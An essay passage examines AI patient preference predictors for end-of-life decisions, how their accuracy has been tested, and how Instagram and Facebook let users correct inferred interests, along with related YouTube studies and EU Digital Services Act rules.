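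Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date and source, under headings for and against treatment. Relatives could see that the patient's doubts were recent and that she had shared them with someone she trusted. Marchegiani acknowledges that they could also see a great deal that she never meant to show them.

The search tool would still have to interpret what it finds about the patient. In Marchegiani's illustration, it lists "My faith is a big part of who I am", from an email introducing her to a colleague, as a sign that she may have wanted treatment, and her registration as an organ donor as a sign that she may not have. Neither is about life support. But relatives can see how weak these inferences are, whereas a fine-tuned model would blend them into its answer.

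### An answer in the patient's voice

A model trained on a patient's messages picks up her style along with her opinions. Marchegiani imagines it telling her family, in that style, "Please keep me alive, I'm scared of dying." The relatives would recognise the voice and might take the sentence for her wish, but the style would be just as convincing if the content came from strangers. Language models also sound confident whether or not they have grounds for it. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, objects that politeness or word choice in the question can change a model's answer, which makes it unclear which answer is its prediction.

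Some of these problems are easy to fix. The system could report its answers in neutral language, and Earp and colleagues want it to state how uncertain each answer is. They also suggest that it could give reasons that people can assess. For example, it could cite an email the patient wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying that he would never want to live like that. Relatives would need to look up the email, because a model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its prediction, or cite a message that doesn't exist. Used this way, the P4 would do much the same job as Marchegiani's search tool.

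In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (2024), an editorial about the P4, Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that even a neutral answer may be hard for a family to resist. Another critic fears that relatives who disagree with the prediction will feel they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify disagreeing with doctors, that disagreeing with the P4 might reveal that a relative is following his own wishes or thinking about money, and that families can choose not to consult it. But a family can't forget a prediction it has already seen, and the investors who discussed companies with an assistant moved towards its ranking even though they noticed its influence.

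Surrogates seem open to predictors under certain conditions. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. Many thought that surrogates should control how doctors use predictors, and some feared that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care. Patients may give less weight to their family's role. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning how often surrogates don't know what patients want.

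### What the tests have measured

The largest recent test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025), used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It tested three models, none of them a language model. One used demographic facts, another used information that hospital records would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6% on participants whose answers were not used in training.

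All three models did better than the participants' own partners. So a model doesn't need very personal information to outperform a partner at this task, which fits the results of the stroke study. But an accuracy of 70.6% means little without the share of people who gave the more common answer. If 65% wanted resuscitation, predicting "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time, and the model would have added less than six percentage points.

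Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, it predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 53% with five examples and 64% with ten. But the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, and the PRISM-X study showed how poorly a simulated person can stand in for a particular real one.

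The National University of Singapore's project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports a higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype that learns from people's responses to medical scenarios. The page omits the number of participants, a baseline, and whether people answered before they saw the system's suggestion. If they saw it first, the suggestion itself may have produced some of the agreement, as made-up film predictions and swapped choices did.

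Earp and colleagues also draw hope from a study outside medicine, in which language models read two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and then answered a social survey on their behalf. The models reproduced people's answers about 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the share of answers the models matched depends on how consistent people were. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models would have matched 68%, the same as the figure for surrogates.

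None of these tests compared a prediction with a decision a real patient faced. They used survey answers, synthetic choices or imagined scenarios, and people may answer differently when the illness is real. The tests also do not match the P4's goal. Earp and colleagues say that the P4 should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, not reproduce a refusal that came only from a terror of needles. That goal is close to identifying an endorsed preference, but a test that compares predictions with people's answers would count a prediction of the refusal as correct.

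### A standard from before the prediction

A film site can compare its predicted rating with the one a member gives after watching the film. The prediction may have influenced the member's rating, but that rating is still evidence. If the doctors stop feeding S, there will be no such evidence. If they continue and she somehow recovers, she may be glad, but Earp and colleagues point out that nobody could be sure she would have said the same before her illness. The illness and the treatment may have changed what she wants, so her later approval would not prove what she wanted before, just as users' satisfaction with a feed that has changed their tastes does not prove that it gave them what they originally wanted.

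A prediction about S therefore has to be judged against what she wanted before she lost capacity, but those wishes can change too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A model could match what S said at 24 but be wrong about what she wanted at 26, and she can no longer point out the error.

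Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who are likely to lose capacity soon. Researchers would make predictions from older data, ask the patients what they want while they can still answer, and ask again if they recover. Two of the P4's critics propose using it earlier, to draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. The approved text would be the patient's own instruction, which meets much of Annoni's objection. But people accept suggestions about themselves rather easily, so it would be safer to ask them the most important questions before showing them the draft.

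## How users can correct an inferred profile, and what European law requires

Since December 2025, Instagram has shown users a summary of the interests it has inferred about them and let them correct it. Meta, which owns Instagram, calls the feature Your Algorithm and has since brought it to Facebook. Users who disagree with an inferred preference can now type a few words, instead of skipping posts and hoping the system adjusts correctly. It is less clear what happens to the correction if they go on behaving as before.

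### What people see and what they can change

Instagram first fills in a list of topics based on each person's activity in the app. An AI-written summary at the top describes the topics Instagram infers the person cares about most. Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) gives "creativity" and "sports hype" as examples. Users can type in topics they want more or less of, and share the list with their followers. According to Social Media Today, tapping a topic brings up sample videos, so people can check what Instagram means by it.

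In a June 2026 statement reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, explained how the system names the topics. Ranking systems place each post on a kind of map, with similar posts close together. A photo of an outfit worn by the actor Colman Domingo is near a video by his stylist, which is near "men's fashion". Until recently these positions were only numbers, but a language model can now describe a cluster of posts in words. Mosseri wrote that users' conversation with the system had become "one-sided", because it learned from their taps but they could not tell it what they wanted.

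The feature began with Reels, Instagram's short videos. It reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed on 10 June, according to updates to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). All three use one list of interests, so a change made in one applies to the others. Posts that Instagram recommends because of a listed interest now carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to change their preferences.

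Facebook's version followed in October. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that people can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. Trattner (2026) points out in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* that a request such as "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" is easier to write than to set in a menu.

When the feature reached the main feed, users still could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). A reporter who tried to add "ads" to the list of things to see less of got an error message (Engadget, *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*). Mosseri said Instagram was working on letting users ask for particular people, moods and types of content. But the changes he previewed later that month mostly added ways to reach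 the topic list, and Hutchinson (2026) judged in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that they left out some of users' biggest requests.

Leaving out moods matters because a topic describes only part of what people like about a video. Meta's engineers found that whether a video matches someone's interests also depends on sound, production style, mood and motivation. For example, someone may want to hear about her friend's illness from calm doctors and never from people selling miracle cures, but a list of topics has one entry for both.

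### When a correction conflicts with behaviour

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, begins with a case much like that of the woman with the lymphoma videos, except that the watching lasts two weeks instead of one evening. Suppose she then opens Your Algorithm and removes "cancer". A week later she sees a post about a new treatment, perhaps because a cousin shared it or the system filed it under "science", and spends forty seconds on it.

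A simplified system shows what is at stake. It keeps a score for each topic and recommends any topic that scores above 5. Her two weeks of videos have raised "cancer" to 8. The designers could treat her removal in either of two ways:

- As a signal, the removal subtracts 6 points, which leaves 2. Each related post she lingers on adds 1 point. After four such posts the score is 6, and the topic returns without her having asked for it.
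- As a rule, the removal blocks recommendations about cancer whatever the score is. Her forty seconds may still go into the log, but the topic stays out until she lifts the block or it reaches an end date she chose.

According to Trattner, Meta says that written instructions can change recommendations within the same session, but that its system combines them with existing signals. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that, in a November 2026 explainer, Meta's engineers said a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period. The boost makes sense because a new topic has no history of clicks to support it. Once the boost ends, how often the topic appears presumably depends on what the person does. If she adds "walking" but spends more time watching illness videos, walking may appear less often in her feed again.

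Other controls also have limited effects, though the limits differ.

| Control | What the user can express | Limit on its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" (2022) | A view on one post | Temporarily changes the rank of that post and similar ones |
| "Dear Algo" on Threads, Meta's text-based network | A written request, made in a public post | Lasts three days |
| TikTok's Manage Topics | More or less of broad categories such as travel | Does not remove a subject entirely |
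| Instagram's reset | A wish to start again | The system learns again from later behaviour |

Facebook has since renamed its buttons "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). MediaPost's *New Updates Give Facebook Users More Control Over Their Feed* reported that their effect was temporary. On Threads, a user's request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That can suit the article's examples, which include seeing more posts during a live basketball game and avoiding talk of a television series one hasn't watched yet, but it is far too short for someone who wants to stop seeing videos about cancer.

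The system can also use words that people didn't mean as instructions. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise their content and ads. A woman who asks Meta's assistant which hiking boots to buy for her father has typed a sentence, as she would in Your Algorithm, but she hasn't asked for posts about hiking.

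### Which corrections should last

Trattner argues that removing an inferred interest should have a defined effect. He proposes three requirements:

1. An explicit pause or removal stays in force for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it.
2. People can suspend one inferred interest and keep the preferences that are useful to them.
3. The platform explains how it will choose recommendations afterwards.

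The app should take a user's request literally. Seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, so the app should make clear which one she is making. If she pauses recommended disaster videos, the newspapers she follows should stay in her feed, and she should still be able to search for their coverage. Because topics overlap, the app should also show her how it has interpreted her request, so that she can correct the interpretation too.

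There are good reasons to let preferences adapt. A runner who removes "running" while injured may recover and forget that she removed it. A person may also be wrong about what she wants, as Ekstrand and Willemsen warned. A strict rule also makes misclassification more harmful. Engadget's reporter added "snowboarding" and soon saw a clip with that label that showed freestyle skiing. If the reporter had banned snowboarding, the same mistake would have hidden the skiing clip. A system that never shows a topic can also gather little evidence that someone has started to like it, as with the niche items in Besbes and colleagues' model.

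Trattner accepts part of this case and would let "show less" remain adaptive as long as its meaning is clear. The woman's case supports his stricter treatment of removals. She removed the topic of cancer partly because she kept watching videos about it. We would expect her to linger on another one even if her wishes had stayed the same, so lingering is little evidence that they have changed.

Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose that one in ten people who remove a topic later want it back. Those who want it back linger on 80% of the related posts they see, and those who don't still linger on 60%. After one lingering look, the odds that she wants the topic back are

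(1/9) × (0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.15

or a probability of about 13%, up from 10%. Now suppose that 40% of those who want the topic back search for it by name, compared with 2% of the others. A search would raise the odds to

(1/9) × (0.4/0.02) ≈ 2.2

or a probability of about 69%. Ten lingering looks would not be ten independent pieces of evidence either, because the same fear could explain all of them.

A platform could therefore keep the removal and treat a search or a newly followed account as a reason to ask whether she wants the topic back. It would do better to ask the next day than while she is absorbed in a video. If it keeps the removal when she does want the topic back, she misses some recommendations that she can still find by searching. Wrongly reversing the removal would show her what she asked not to see, and she may conclude that the control doesn't work.

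Some users also like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind, as Meta noted in 2022. Someone may like a cousin's tenth holiday photo to be kind, then choose "show less" because they want fewer such photos in their feed. Both actions can be sincere, and a system that adds them together will get both wrong.

### Do the buttons work?

The best-known test is Mozilla's 2022 study of YouTube, *Does This Button Work?*, by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, and in a control group it sent nothing. The researchers searched more than 500 million recommendations for videos similar to those the volunteers had rejected. Research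 assistants judged the similarity of a sample of video pairs, and a model trained on their judgements assessed the remaining pairs.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

People whose button sent "Not interested" still got 89 unwanted recommendations for every 100 in the control group. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence of the signals' effect on people willing to install such an extension. YouTube objected that the study overlooked how its controls work, and said they do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. The objection is partly fair, since Mozilla counted similar videos from any channel, and a user may have meant to reject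 only one video. But YouTube was also conceding that the button did less than many people would expect from its name. The most effective signal, a request to stop recommending one channel, also had the clearest scope.

A later audit got a much higher figure. Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), used programs that imitated users. Each program watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used one method of removing that topic from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. Recommendations beside a video barely changed, but watching the topic had not affected them much either.

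The 88% and 11% figures are compatible because the studies measured different things. The programs pressed the button repeatedly and did nothing to contradict it, whereas Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as normal. So the button can work well when all of a user's later behaviour is consistent with it. Mozilla's lower figure may partly reflect people who rejected a video and then watched something similar, though neither study isolated that cause.

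An auditor could test this by having programs remove a topic, then making half of them linger on related posts. If the topic came back only for that half, behaviour would have overridden the instruction. Trattner proposes similar checks for newer controls, including whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. We can't tell from the YouTube results whether behaviour overrides instructions in Your Algorithm, which works on named topics and uses language models to interpret requests. The reporter's snowboarding trial shows only that one added topic took effect quickly.

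Users also need to know that a control exists. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% did not know about the "Not interested" button. Of those who did, 83% said they had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is just under half of the whole sample. The figures don't show how often they used it. Instagram's announcements of Your Algorithm include no figures for its use. In June 2026 Mosseri said the company was looking for more ways to make people aware of it, which suggests that many were not. Someone who never opens the list gets a feed based on the system's default inferences. Trattner says better controls cannot replace safe defaults for such people.

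### What European law requires

The European Union's main law on recommenders is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 27 requires all online platforms except those run by small companies to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and any options users have for changing or influencing them. This explanation must appear in the platform's terms, in plain language, and cover the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to choose between them, and change their choice at any time, directly from the part of the service where the content is ranked.

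Article 38 adds a duty for very large platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For every recommender system they run, they must give users at least one version that works without profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their preferences and interests. Article 38 therefore lets people avoid a feed based on attributed preferences, but doesn't give them a way to correct those preferences.

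| Measure | What it asks of platforms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Explain the main parameters and options, and make any choice between orderings easy to reach | Whether to let people edit inferred interests at all |
| Article 38 | Offer an option without profiling for each recommender system | How the profiled feed should respond to corrections |
| 2025 guidelines on minors | Offer complete, permanent resets and feedback with swift, direct and lasting effects | Voluntary, and written for minors |
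| Digital Fairness Act | Nothing yet | Still in preparation in November 2026 |

The guidelines on minors come closest to Trattner's first requirement. The Commission published them in July 2025 to explain how platforms can meet their duty under the DSA to protect children. They also advise platforms to prioritise what children say they want over signals from their behaviour. Platforms do not have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission takes them into account when it assesses whether a platform has met its duty. Trattner would extend the guidelines' coverage of lasting effects to users of all ages.

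In a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta on 2 October 2025 to preserve users' choice of a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. Both apps let people switch to such a feed, but returned them to the profiled one when they left that section or reopened the app. The court ruled that a choice that does not last conflicts with the DSA's purpose of giving users real control over what they see. It treated the design as a prohibited "dark pattern", an interface that distorts people's ability to decide freely. Meta had two weeks to preserve each user's choice and make the option easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The order covered users in the Netherlands and was provisional, as it came from summary proceedings. Meta appealed.

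The ruling concerned a choice between two feeds and did not decide what happens when someone removes a topic from a profiled feed. A lawyer could argue that the same reasoning applies, because if the topic later returns, the platform has also undone the user's choice without telling them. Meta could answer that it never promised a permanent removal and that Article 27 requires it to explain its options, not to offer any particular one. Neither Article 27 nor Article 38 requires platforms to show people a list of their inferred interests, to keep a removed topic out of an adult's recommendations, or to offer a full reset.

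How much the duty to explain helps users depends on the explanation they get. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms, found in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that a Facebook policy had dropped its list of factors that shape the feed, along with links for managing them. This removal doesn't show a breach, because a company can put the information in another document, and Meta describes its ranking systems and controls on separate pages. But users who want to correct their profiles then have to know to look there.

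Data protection law separately gives people in the EU a right to see the personal data a company holds about them and to have inaccurate data corrected. The right to correction is hard to apply to an inferred interest. If a user finished fourteen videos about lymphoma, the log of them is accurate. The mistake is inferring from the log that she is "interested in cancer", and the company could defend that entry as a correct prediction of what she will watch.

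The Digital Fairness Act could settle some of these questions, since the Commission's preparatory work on it includes unfair personalisation. Trattner wants the Act to add to existing duties while regulators continue to enforce them. A useful rule would have to specify what a removal covers and how long it lasts, because a platform could satisfy a general right to "control" with a button that has an 11% effect.

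### Does the list report interests or suggest them?

Each topic that Your Algorithm presents as something a person is already into depends on two inferences, one from behaviour to a cluster of posts and another from the cluster to a name. Either can be wrong. Someone who looks at photos of Colman Domingo because she admires his acting could find "men's fashion" on her list, although she has no interest in clothes. When Meta compared its older rules for inferring interests with people's survey answers, fewer than half of the matches were right. Your Algorithm may not use those rules, but the result shows how inaccurate such inferences can be.

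Showing people the list makes these mistakes easier to find, but the mistakes could also influence how people see themselves. The students who thought an advertiser had studied their browsing came to see themselves a little more as the advertisement implied, and Your Algorithm openly shows people that it has studied them. The "From Running" labels repeat the attribution on individual posts. Someone who has presented the list to her followers as her own might also be less willing to disown an entry later. None of this shows that the list changes what people want, and they can reject a topic that doesn't fit what they remember of themselves.

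A person who leaves a topic on the list may agree with it, but she may also not have opened the page, or may think the topic too trivial to remove. A company that counted every unedited topic as confirmed would be treating inaction as a stated preference.

An experiment could test whether listing an interest in a user's profile helps create that interest. Instagram could add a harmless topic, such as "pottery", to the lists of a random group of users whose activity gave no sign of it, while leaving their recommendations unchanged. If these users later searched for pottery more often than a control group did, the label would have influenced them. A second group could get pottery videos without the label, to measure the effect of the feed alone. If people mostly deleted the added topic and kept the inferred ones, their corrections would be fairly good evidence of what they want.

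Instagram could also ask people to type in some interests before it shows them the list. Those interests could not have come from reading the list, though they might have come from a year of watching the feed. People would forget some things that they would recognise on the list, so a topic that appeared only there could still be a real interest.
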